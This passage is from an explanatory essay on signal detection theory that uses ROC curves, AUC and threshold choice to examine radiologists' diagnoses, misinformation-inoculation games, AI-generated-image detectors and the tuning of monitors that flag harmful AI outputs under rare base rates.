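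That shortcut needs several points. With only one, the estimated area is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, which depends heavily on the threshold. For the d′ = 1.5 detector, whose true AUC is 0.856, the estimate is 0.60 at 1% false alarms, 0.74 at 10%, 0.77 at 30% and 0.68 at 60%.

Dividing recall by the false-alarm rate is worse. The same detector has a ratio of 20 at 1% false alarms and 2.8 at 30%, so a stricter threshold alone can look like better discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe how this ratio misled researchers studying police line-ups. Showing witnesses one face at a time produced a higher ratio than showing all the faces together, so researchers took it to be the better procedure. In 2012 Mickes and colleagues compared the ROC curves and concluded that showing the faces together was better. Research on reasoning has faced a similar problem. *Characterizing belief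 bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses evidence that apparent differences in how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones may come from using linear measures.

Varying the payoffs tests whether a person's threshold moves, which ratings don't test. An analyst might earn £5 for each fake caught and lose £1 for each false alarm in one session, with the amounts swapped in the next. If the two operating points differ and both lie on the curve drawn from the analyst's ratings, the threshold has moved but discrimination hasn't changed. Changing the share of fakes can also shift the threshold, though people who aren't told the share need several trials to learn it.

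### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Some diagnosed it much more often than others, and those who diagnosed more of it also missed more of it. This doesn't fit the usual explanation that radiologists differ in caution. If they shared one ROC curve and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more pneumonia should have missed less of it.

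If one radiologist diagnoses more patients than another but also misses more cases, the two can't be on the same ROC curve. Suppose each sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. The more skilled radiologist has a d′ of 2.5 and a false alarm rate of 5%, and so diagnoses 125 patients and misses 20 cases. The other has a d′ of 1.5 and a false alarm rate of 10%, and so diagnoses 149 patients and misses 41 cases. If they were on the same curve, the extra diagnoses would have come from a lower threshold, which can't increase misses.

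This inference is valid only if the radiologists see comparable patients. If the second radiologist had seen 200 pneumonia cases instead of 100, diagnoses would have risen from 149 to 198 and misses from 41 to 82 with no change in skill or threshold. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu therefore studied settings where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Establishing which patients had pneumonia was harder. They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one soon afterwards, which leaves out anyone with pneumonia who recovered untreated.

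Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Thresholds also matter, and the best threshold depends on skill. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than treating a healthy patient, so a radiologist who reads X-rays less well has good reason to diagnose more readily. Telling everyone to diagnose at the same rate doesn't allow for this. If the weaker radiologist in the example had to match the other's 5% false-alarm rate, misses would rise from 41 to 56. They conclude that policies to improve skill perform better than uniform guidelines.

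### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a following by spreading fake news. The game teaches six techniques, including conspiracy theories and emotional language, to help players recognise them later. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Experiments usually ask participants to rate the reliability of true and fake headlines before and after playing. Early studies reported that participants rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, and concluded that they had become better at spotting misinformation.

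Lower ratings for fakes could also mean that players had come to distrust everything. Some early studies collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis or didn't report them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the raw data from five papers, including Basol and colleagues (2020) and Maertens and colleagues (2021). They calculated each participant's AUC and an index of bias from −1 to 1. A higher index means the person called more news fake, whether it was or not.

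| | People | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues, *Bad News* | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues, control | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment, *Bad News* | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment, control | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

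In eight groups that played a misinformation game, bias rose by 0.57 standard deviations, clearly more than the 0.16 in five control groups. The AUC rose by 0.17 in the game groups and 0.09 in the controls, a difference of 0.08 that was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for that difference, so the games may still have improved discrimination modestly. The claim in the paper's title that they "do not improve" discrimination is stronger than this interval supports.

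Mean ratings can make a shifted threshold look like better discrimination because ROC curves are bowed. If someone with a d′ of 1.5 becomes more suspicious and goes from catching 59% of fakes to catching 84%, the share of true headlines they wrongly call fake rises from 10% to 30%. Belief in fakes falls by 25 points and belief in true news by only 20, which looks like better discrimination, but the person has only moved along the same ROC curve by lowering their threshold for calling news fake. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, by Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, extends the criticism to studies that subtract the average rating of fakes from the average rating of true news.

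The largest of the five papers did show a gain in AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, among 13,564 players. But its true headlines came from widely reported events, and its fake ones were made up. Players were unlikely to start doubting news they already knew was true, so growing suspicion would mostly have affected how they judged the fake headlines.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion with independent data. Four student teams repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with 353 undergraduates and eight true tweets instead of three. After the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. The AUC didn't change, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect on it by about eight to one. One team, however, found a slightly larger drop for false tweets.

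An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found a much bigger improvement in discrimination, of 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in it saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. It found no significant change in discrimination or bias. Its sample was planned to detect an effect of 0.30, so the study could easily have missed a small one.

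By contrast, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) found that the training improved discrimination without increasing bias. Their paper, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering videos as well as games. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically obvious signs, pooling more of them doesn't correct it. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues that found more scepticism and no better discrimination.

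This objection applies to both sides, since the 2023 reanalysis used the same group's experiments. The independent studies deserve extra weight for that reason, and they point to a threshold shift for *Bad News* as people originally played it. It is less clear whether the wider family of games and videos also improves discrimination, but the larger meta-analysis is a good reason to think that some of them do.

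Feedback may be what the original game lacked. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), a team that includes the researchers behind *Bad News*, added an exercise that told players whether they had judged each headline correctly. Players improved mainly at recognising real news. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in one experiment with 2,558 players, bias rose by 0.35 standard deviations without the exercise and 0.16 with it, while discrimination barely changed either way. In another, with 882 players, discrimination rose by 0.19 and bias fell slightly. Players weren't randomly assigned in the first comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

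### Did the threshold move, or the scores?

Even a pure change in bias has two possible causes. Players may find each headline as credible as before but set a higher threshold for believing it. Or they may keep the same threshold but find every headline, true or fake, less credible. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that both changes produce identical rates, so neither the AUC nor the bias index can distinguish them.

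Both explanations are plausible here. Most of the tests contained far more fake headlines than true ones, and participants who noticed may have become more willing to answer "fake". This can't fully explain the rise in bias, because bias also rose in the *Go Viral!* tests, which had equal numbers of each. Real newspapers also use emotional and polarising language, so players who learned to spot these techniques may have found them in true stories as well.

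The distinction affects the remedy. Telling people how common fake news is might correct a threshold that had moved too far, whereas people who see manipulation everywhere may need practice with true stories that use the same techniques. The cause is easier to identify in software, because if a new version of a classifier flags more images, its developer can compare the saved scores from both versions to see whether the scores changed or only the threshold.

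## What resetting the threshold recovers in image detectors

The Dublin comparison recorded only one operating point for each tool, but several 2026 studies kept the detectors' scores and published AUCs alongside recall. If a detector has low recall but a high AUC, its threshold is probably too high, and the AUC gives a rough idea of how much recall would improve with a lower threshold.

### Identical results from unequal detectors

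*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. Five were commercial services, seven were general-purpose language models that accept images, and 24 were open-source classifiers. The fakes were deliberately difficult and included face swaps, stills from AI-generated videos and photographs with one small edited region. The study converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold throughout.

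At that threshold, TruthScan, a commercial service, and Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's general-purpose models, each caught 28 of the 79 fakes, or 35%, and flagged none of the real images. But TruthScan's AUC was 0.923 and Claude's was 0.791, so TruthScan's scores separated the fakes from the real images much better.

Rearranging the equal-width model's formula for the AUC gives d′ = √2 × z(AUC), which is 2.02 for TruthScan. At a 10% false-alarm rate, z is −1.28, so the predicted recall is Φ(2.02 − 1.28), or 77%. Claude's d′ is 1.15, which gives a predicted recall of 45%. The table adds three detectors. The paper leaves adjusted thresholds to future work, so the table's last column comes from this calculation.

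| | Recall at 0.5 | Real images flagged at 0.5 | AUC | Predicted recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.923 | 77% |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 | 0.900 | 70% |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 | 0.890 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.791 | 45% |
| dima806_ai_vs_real | 100% | 19 of 21 | 0.655 | 24% |

The commercial services Hive and Reality Defender have nearly the same AUC, but Hive catches 30% of the fakes and Reality Defender catches 84%. A difference in thresholds would produce this gap, which suggests that Hive could catch far more fakes if its users accepted a few false alarms. The model's predictions are rough, however. Reality Defender flagged about 10% of the real images, and its recall was 17 points higher than the model predicts for that false alarm rate.

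The open-source classifier in the last row has the opposite problem, flagging nearly everything. Its accuracy of 81% was the third highest in the study, but only because 79% of the images were fake. Its threshold is clearly too low, but if we raised it until the classifier flagged just 10% of real images, it would catch only about a quarter of the fakes.

No threshold would make another open-source classifier, wvolf_vit, work well. Its AUC is 0.168, meaning that a random fake usually scores lower than a random real image. It caught 19% of the fakes and flagged 67% of the real images. Deshmukh and colleagues' own results for this model contradict their statement that no model did badly on both kinds of image.

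### What 21 real images can show

In the equal-width model, detectors with different values of d′ can't share an operating point, so TruthScan and Claude probably have different ones. A recall of 35% puts the threshold 0.37 standard deviations above the average score for fakes, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.8% for TruthScan and 6% for Claude. This difference could easily be missed in a test with only 21 real images, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 6% would still classify all of them correctly about a quarter of the time.

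If Claude already flags 6% of real images, a new threshold that let it flag 10% would raise its recall only from 35% to 45%. Deshmukh and colleagues name Claude, TruthScan and Hive as detectors whose default thresholds make poor use of their scores. That explains the low recall of TruthScan and Hive well, but it explains little of Claude's.

All these figures are uncertain. A perfect record on 21 real images is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, and one more false alarm would raise the measured rate by almost five percentage points. Hanley and McNeil's formula, a standard approximation, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.97 for TruthScan's AUC and 0.70 to 0.89 for Claude's. Across those intervals, the predicted recall at a 10% false-alarm rate ranges from 63% to 93% for TruthScan and from 29% to 66% for Claude.

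Even an exact AUC would not determine the shape of the ROC curve. The AUC is the average, over the 21 real images, of the share of fakes that score higher. TruthScan's AUC is 0.077 below 1, a total shortfall of 1.6 across the 21 images. If the three highest-scoring real images accounted equally for all of it, each would score higher than 54% of the fakes, and TruthScan could catch only 46% of the fakes without flagging all three.

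*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, as its hardest test set has 60,000 real images. One of its detectors, DMID, had an AUC of about 0.92 on fakes from a version of the FLUX image generator. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 35% of them and flagged fewer than 1% of real images. This profile is almost the same as TruthScan's, but here there are enough real images to measure the false-alarm rate. The equal-width model fits DMID's results well, predicting 37% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it predicts 76% recall.

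### Why unfamiliar fakes score as real

Thresholds that are too high have a common cause, according to *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026). A detector trained on one generator's fakes can learn to detect that generator's traces, such as noise at certain frequencies or inconsistent edges, and to classify an image as real when they are absent. Fakes from another generator lack those traces, so their scores shift towards "real" and fewer reach the threshold.

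The score here is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the image is fake, and the detector flags an image when its logit is above zero. For a well-trained detector, the logit is the sum of two terms. One compares how probable the image is among the training fakes with how probable it is among real images, and the other is the log of the ratio of fakes to real images in the training set. A new generator makes the first term wrong, and a new base rate makes the second term wrong. The correct logit is therefore

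correct logit = original logit + Δ(image).

In general, the correction Δ differs from one image to the next. Yang and colleagues assume that real images don't change and that Δ is roughly the same for every new fake. Under these assumptions, a single number corrects all the scores. Adding a number to every logit has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged.

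Resetting the threshold can help when a detector still scores fakes differently from real images. In an invented example, the training fakes score 11 standard deviations above real images on average, and the threshold is halfway, at 5.5. Fakes from a new generator average only 4. The detector catches 7% of them, and if half the images are fake, its accuracy is 53%. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises accuracy to 98%, because the two groups are still far apart. If another generator's fakes have the same average score and spread as real images, accuracy at the original threshold is 50%, almost the same as for the first generator, but no threshold can improve it.

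Both occur in Yang and colleagues' tests on GenImage, a benchmark with equal numbers of real images and fakes from eight generators. The detectors had trained on fakes from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

- RINE, a 2024 detector, was 53.2% accurate on images from the diffusion model GLIDE. A new threshold, fitted on 100 labelled images, raised this to 97.3%.
- CNNSpot, a 2020 detector, was 50.0% accurate on images from BigGAN, an older generator. The same procedure left it at 49.1%.

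RINE's scores already separated the GLIDE images from real ones almost perfectly before the threshold was reset. No threshold would have worked well for CNNSpot on BigGAN images, because its scores barely distinguished them from real ones.

### Fitting the threshold with and without labels

For labelled images, Yang and colleagues smooth the scores of the real images and of the fakes into two curves and choose the threshold with the lowest sum of miss rate and false-alarm rate. For unlabelled images, they set the threshold at roughly the average score of the whole sample, assuming that the scores of the real images and of the fakes form two humps on either side of it. The table shows each detector's average accuracy over the eight GenImage generators.

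| | Original threshold | Fitted with labels | Fitted without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 69.4% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| FreDect | 70.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| Fusing | 76.2% | 90.2% | 80.9% |
| LNP | 74.8% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| LGrad | 72.3% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| UnivFD | 77.1% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| RINE | 81.8% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| AIDE | 88.2% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Effort | 91.4% | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Average | 77.9% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

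On a second benchmark with 16 generators, average accuracy rose from 77.7% to 84.3% when the threshold was reset with labels and to 82.7% when it was reset without them. The GenImage averages understate the effect on unfamiliar fakes because they include three generators on which every detector was at least 92% accurate before the reset.

For most detectors, using labels to fit the threshold improves accuracy little, although Fusing's average is 9 points higher with labels. When a detector's scores are poor, fitting a threshold without labels can lower accuracy. On BigGAN images, this cut CNNSpot's accuracy from 50.0% to 38.1%. With equal numbers of real and fake images, 38% accuracy means the false-alarm rate exceeds recall by 24 points. More real images than fakes scored above the new threshold, so CNNSpot was giving many real images higher scores than fakes. The procedure cannot detect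 this without labels.

The unlabelled version also relies on the benchmarks' even split between real and fake images. If only 1% of the images were fake, the overall average score would be close to the average for real images, and a threshold set there could flag about half of all real images.

Gains are also likely to be smaller in practice because Yang and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each generator, using images from that generator. The operator of a website that receives images from many generators doesn't know which threshold to apply to each image, and a compromise threshold would lose some of the improvement.

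The method helped much less on Chameleon, a collection of fakes that people had mistaken for photographs. RINE gained 44 points on GLIDE images but only 0.3 points on Chameleon, from 58.5% to 58.8%. The scores of real and fake images overlapped heavily for all nine detectors, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that moving the threshold may not be enough in such cases. Gushchin and colleagues found that a published version of RINE had similar trouble scoring fake images above real ones. Its AUC was 0.97 on GenImage but 0.55 on their hardest images, and 0.44 after they altered those images with processing such as compression and blurring.

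### Real photographs shift too

The correction assumes that real images keep their scores from one collection to the next. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested this in *LAION-Mobile* by running most of their twelve detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photographs. They had fitted each threshold on another collection, either a set of older GAN images or the recent NTIRE 2026 benchmark, so that the miss rate there equalled the false-alarm rate.

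The share of phone photographs that UnivFD flagged depended heavily on which image collection was used to set the threshold. It flagged 0.2% of them with the threshold from the GAN images and 39.1% with the threshold from the recent benchmark. However, with the stricter GAN threshold, it detected almost none of the recent fakes.

Von Stryk and Keuper call such false-alarm rates an artefact of calibration. But UnivFD's poor separation of fake images from real ones is enough to explain its rate. Its AUC on the recent benchmark was 0.60, and in the equal-width model a detector with that AUC has to flag about 43% of real images to miss only 43% of fakes. UnivFD flagged 39% of phone photographs, which is close to that.

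Effort is a clearer case of real images' scores shifting. Its AUC on the recent benchmark was 0.46, so the equal-error threshold should flag roughly half of the benchmark's real images, but it flagged 91% of the phone photographs. These photographs must have scored higher than the benchmark's real images, contrary to the assumption that only fakes shift. Anyone who resets a threshold needs both real and fake images of the kind the detector will see.

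### Fakes that have circulated online

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They found the fakes through news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, and people checked the evidence for each one. They tested three families of detector. The visual detectors are AI image classifiers that give a score. The forensic specialists are language models trained to judge images and, in most cases, explain the verdict, and are quite different from the forensic tools in the Dublin study. The general-purpose models include versions of Gemini, GPT and Kimi.

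| | Number tested | Average recall | Average false-alarm rate | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 0.7 |
| Forensic specialists | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 0.8 |
| General-purpose models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 1.8 |

The last column averages the d′ values implied by each detector's recall and false-alarm rate. The forensic specialists caught more fakes than the visual detectors, but they also flagged more photographs, and their average d′ is almost the same. A lower threshold would produce most of their advantage in recall. One of them, FakeVLM, caught 67% of the fakes but flagged half of the photographs.

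The general-purpose models caught more fakes and raised fewer false alarms, and changing a threshold can't do both. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and flagged 1.6% of the photographs. These models gave only a verdict, so their d′ values depend on the equal-width assumption, but the direction of the difference does not depend on it.

Part of the explanation may be that these models can use information that isn't in the pixels. One of the fakes shows the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi-K3 flagged it, citing oddities in the letters and flames and the sign's survival of the January 2025 wildfires. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same image because the lighting and terrain looked right.

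Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a crop of the image alone for 126 of the fakes. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' average recall by 12.8 points and raised the visual detectors' by 5. The general-purpose models' recall fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event. None of the real photographs had a second version, so the test can't show whether the surrounding post helps these models tell real from fake or whether captions and watermarks just make them more likely to label any image fake.

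The table uses the cropped images, but it may still overstate how well the general-purpose models perform. Their training data could include some of the fakes, or fact-checks of them. Two news websites also supplied 59% of the real photographs, and amateur pictures might cause more false alarms.

### How much of the lost recall a threshold could restore

The ten visual detectors averaged 28% recall with 11.6% false alarms on the circulating fakes, compared with 72% recall and 12.8% false alarms on eight other benchmarks. A detector that flags almost no real images may gain recall from a lower threshold with few added false alarms, as RINE did on GLIDE images. As a group, these detectors could not do the same, because they already flagged more than a tenth of the real photographs.

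AUC also fell for all ten detectors, by between 0.07 and 0.45, and the average dropped from 0.86 to 0.61. In the equal-width model, an AUC of 0.86 gives about 63% recall at the detectors' observed false-alarm rate. The fall in recall to 28% therefore happened mostly because the detectors became worse at ranking generated images above real ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The equal-width model fits some detectors badly. The unequal-width model can be fitted instead, using a detector's AUC and its observed operating point. B-Free had the highest AUC of the ten detectors on these images, 0.75, and caught 36% of the fakes with 3% false alarms. The fitted curve predicts 50% recall at 10% false alarms. By that estimate, lowering the threshold to allow 10% false alarms would recover 14 of the 64 percentage points of recall that B-Free lacks. Recovering any of the other 50 would require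 accepting still more false alarms or improving the detector's scores.

PE-518, a classifier that Yu and colleagues built, had the best results of the ten on the other benchmarks, with 93% recall at 2.7% false alarms. On the circulating fakes, it caught 23% with 1.7% false alarms. Lowering its threshold would probably recover little of the lost recall, because its AUC had fallen from 0.99 to 0.57. The fitted curve predicts 35% recall at 10% false alarms, compared with 29% from flagging extra images at random until false alarms reached the same rate.

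A threshold can classify both an edited photograph and its original correctly only if the edited version scores higher. Yu and colleagues matched 20 edited images with their originals, including a picture of a shopfront from which someone had removed two parked vehicles to make it seem that a fire hazard was gone. PE-518 gave the edited version the higher score in 9 of the 20 pairs, and the best three detectors did so in 14, compared with an average of 10 for guessing. Even when a detector orders the pairs correctly, one threshold may not work for all of them. B-Free ordered 13 pairs correctly but classified both images correctly in only four.

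## Choosing a threshold from costs and base rates

The image studies reset their thresholds by rules that treat the miss rate and the false-alarm rate alike. In the equal-width model, such rules put the threshold midway between the two averages. That suits a test with equal numbers of fake and real images, where neither error is worse than the other. But when a monitor screens an AI system's outputs, harmful outputs may be one in many thousands, and missing one may do far more damage than flagging a harmless answer. Two classical rules from statistics apply to such cases.

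### Weighing the two errors

Both rules use the likelihood ratio from radar theory, which here is how common a score is among harmful outputs divided by how common it is among harmless ones. If p is the base rate of harmful outputs, we can find the decision with the lowest expected cost in three steps.

1. Before anyone sees the score, the odds that the output is harmful are p/(1−p). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the score.
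2. Passing the output risks a miss, and flagging it risks a false alarm. Flagging has the lower expected cost when the odds of harm exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.
3. The detector should therefore flag the output when **likelihood ratio > [(1−p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]**.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this expected-cost rule in 1954. Swets and colleagues' version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, so the "cost of a miss" should be the whole difference in value between missing a harmful output and catching it. They also say that anyone unable or unwilling to estimate the individual costs can use their ratio alone.

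In medicine, the harms of a miss and a false alarm can sometimes be measured in the same unit. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) gives a screening example in which early detection is worth half a year of survival and a false positive does harm equal to 0.05 years, so a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

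In the equal-width model, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the rule amounts to a single threshold. A score of x has a likelihood ratio of exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to the required ratio and solving for x gives

**threshold = d′/2 + ln(required ratio)/d′.**

If the base rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, the odds against harm are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio is about 10, whose natural logarithm is 2.30. For a good detector, with a d′ of 3, the best threshold is then 1.5 + 2.30/3, or 2.27, which gives about 77% recall and a 1.2% false alarm rate. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the required ratio is almost exactly 1, so the best threshold drops to the midpoint, 1.5, and the same detector has about 93% recall and a 6.7% false alarm rate.

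Making as few errors as possible means giving misses and false alarms equal weight, which raises the required ratio to 9,999 and the threshold to 4.57. Out of a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, the detector would then catch about six of the harmful ones and raise two false alarms.

If the score is a well-calibrated probability of harm, the detector should flag an output when the score exceeds 1/(1 + cost ratio), where the cost ratio is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. For a cost ratio of 1,000, this threshold is about 0.001. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when both errors are equally bad, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in South-East Asian languages, describes 0.5 as the usual choice. Two of the classifiers it tested, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, had their highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at a threshold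 of about 0.1. That threshold may not be right in deployment, because F1 ignores the cost ratio and depends on the proportion of harmful cases in the benchmark.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate

An operator may be able to set a limit of 1% on the false-alarm rate without being able to say how much harm a miss does. The natural goal is then to get as much recall as possible within that limit. If the hypothesis being tested is "this output is innocent", rejecting it when it is true is a false alarm, and accepting it when it is false is a miss. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that for a fixed false-alarm rate, the test with the fewest misses rejects exactly those cases whose likelihood ratio is above some cut-off.

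The best possible detector flags the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios, because this gives the most recall for a given false alarm rate. Suppose one type of output makes up 0.5% of innocent outputs and 20% of harmful ones, a likelihood ratio of 40. Another type also makes up 0.5% of innocent outputs but only 5% of harmful ones, a ratio of 10. An operator who can tolerate a 0.5% false alarm rate gets 20% recall by flagging the first type and 5% by flagging the second. In general, if a detector flags one type of output but passes another with a higher likelihood ratio, it can raise recall without adding false alarms by flagging more of the second type and less of the first.

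The Neyman–Pearson rule and the expected-cost rule therefore rank cases in the same way and differ only in the threshold, which the first sets from the permitted false-alarm rate and the second from the costs and the base rate. Every limit on false alarms thus implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. The table gives the ratio implied by each limit, again for a d′ of 3 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

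| Limit on false alarms | Recall | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 118 | 85 |
| 1% | 75% | 12 | 840 |
| 5% | 91% | 1.5 | 6,500 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.5 | 19,000 |

If the base rate were ten times lower, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. A company that keeps the same 1% limit for a common harm and a very rare one implicitly treats the rare harm as much worse. It should check whether that is what it intends, as it may be.

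*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's internal activations for signs of a harmful answer. It uses a Neyman–Pearson threshold, chosen to catch as many harmful answers as possible within their first 16 tokens while flagging no more than a set share of safe answers. On calibration data from Qwen3-8B, the monitor caught 77% of harmful answers when it flagged 4.8% of safe ones, and 90% when it flagged 10%.

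These two operating points are enough to apply the expected-cost rule without assuming bell curves. The looser limit raises recall by 13.3 points and the false-alarm rate by 5.2 points. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, the looser limit would be the better choice only if one miss were worse than about 3,900 false alarms.

An error-rate limit that holds on calibration data may not hold on new cases. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 innocent outputs in a test, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. To account for this, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calibrates the threshold to control the chosen risk either on average or with high probability. A high-probability guarantee usually requires a more cautious threshold, which worsens the other error rate.

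### A hundred harmful outputs in a million

When harmful outputs are rare, even a monitor with a very low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and its operator can choose between two monitors.

| | Harmful outputs flagged | Innocent outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
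| 60% recall, 0.05% false alarms | 60 | 500 | 11% |

The first monitor catches 35 more harmful outputs but raises about 9,500 more false alarms, or about 271 for each extra catch. If missing a harmful output is worse than 271 false alarms, the first monitor is the better choice, even though more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

It may also be the better detector, even though an operator who chose by precision at the factory settings would have rejected it. Under the equal-width model, its d′ is 4.0 and the other detector's is 3.5. If its threshold were raised until it flagged only 0.05% of innocent outputs, it would catch about 75 of the 100, compared with 60 for the other.

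*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the base-rate argument to software that watches for break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are part of an intrusion. A detector that caught all of these and wrongly flagged just 1 in 100,000 innocent records would have 66% precision. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower precision only to 58%, but raising its false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower precision to about 2%.

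Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful such detectors are. He compared published test results with his target of 1 false alarm in 100,000. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. He acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions, and the tests had used simulated or narrowly selected data.

His conclusion also depends on who reads the alarms. Checking 102 alarms to find two real intrusions is worthwhile if someone has time to check them all and an intrusion does more damage than fifty wasted checks. Axelsson's installation had one security officer with other duties, and he expected that officer to start ignoring alarms long before that point. He had no computer security experiments to draw on, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would stop trusting a device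 if half its alarms were false.

### How many flags people can check

The expected-cost rule assumes someone acts on every flag. If reviewers can check only a fixed number of flags, that number determines the threshold. When harmful outputs are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so a limit on reviews works almost exactly like a Neyman–Pearson limit on the false-alarm rate.

With a d′ of 3 and a cost ratio of 1,000, the best threshold flags about 11,800 of a million outputs. A team that can check only 1,000 has to raise the threshold from 2.27 to 3.10, and the detector then catches 46 of the 100 harmful outputs instead of 77. The likelihood ratio at the new threshold is about 123, so roughly one in 80 of the outputs just below it is harmful. Checking 80 more outputs to prevent a miss that is as bad as 1,000 false alarms is clearly worthwhile, which justifies hiring more reviewers. *Intrusion-Detection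 Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies as a cheaper alternative, a compromise between the expense of acting on every alarm and the futility of ignoring them.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they seem to make more when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People can also be more likely to miss a rare kind of target, even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

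People who review a monitor's flags see only the flagged outputs, so the base rate they face is the monitor's precision. For the 95% monitor that is 0.9%, close to the lowest target rate in the 2005 experiment. If its reviewers also missed 30%, they would confirm about 67 of the 95 harmful outputs it flagged. If reviewers of the 60% monitor's shorter list missed only 7%, they would confirm 56. The lower threshold's advantage would shrink from 35 harmful outputs to about 11.

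Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see how searchers respond when targets are rare. Searchers became much less willing to report a target, with a criterion shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their discriminability didn't change reliably (the estimated change was 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report bigger criterion shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average, but this bias can't easily explain such a large difference between the two results.

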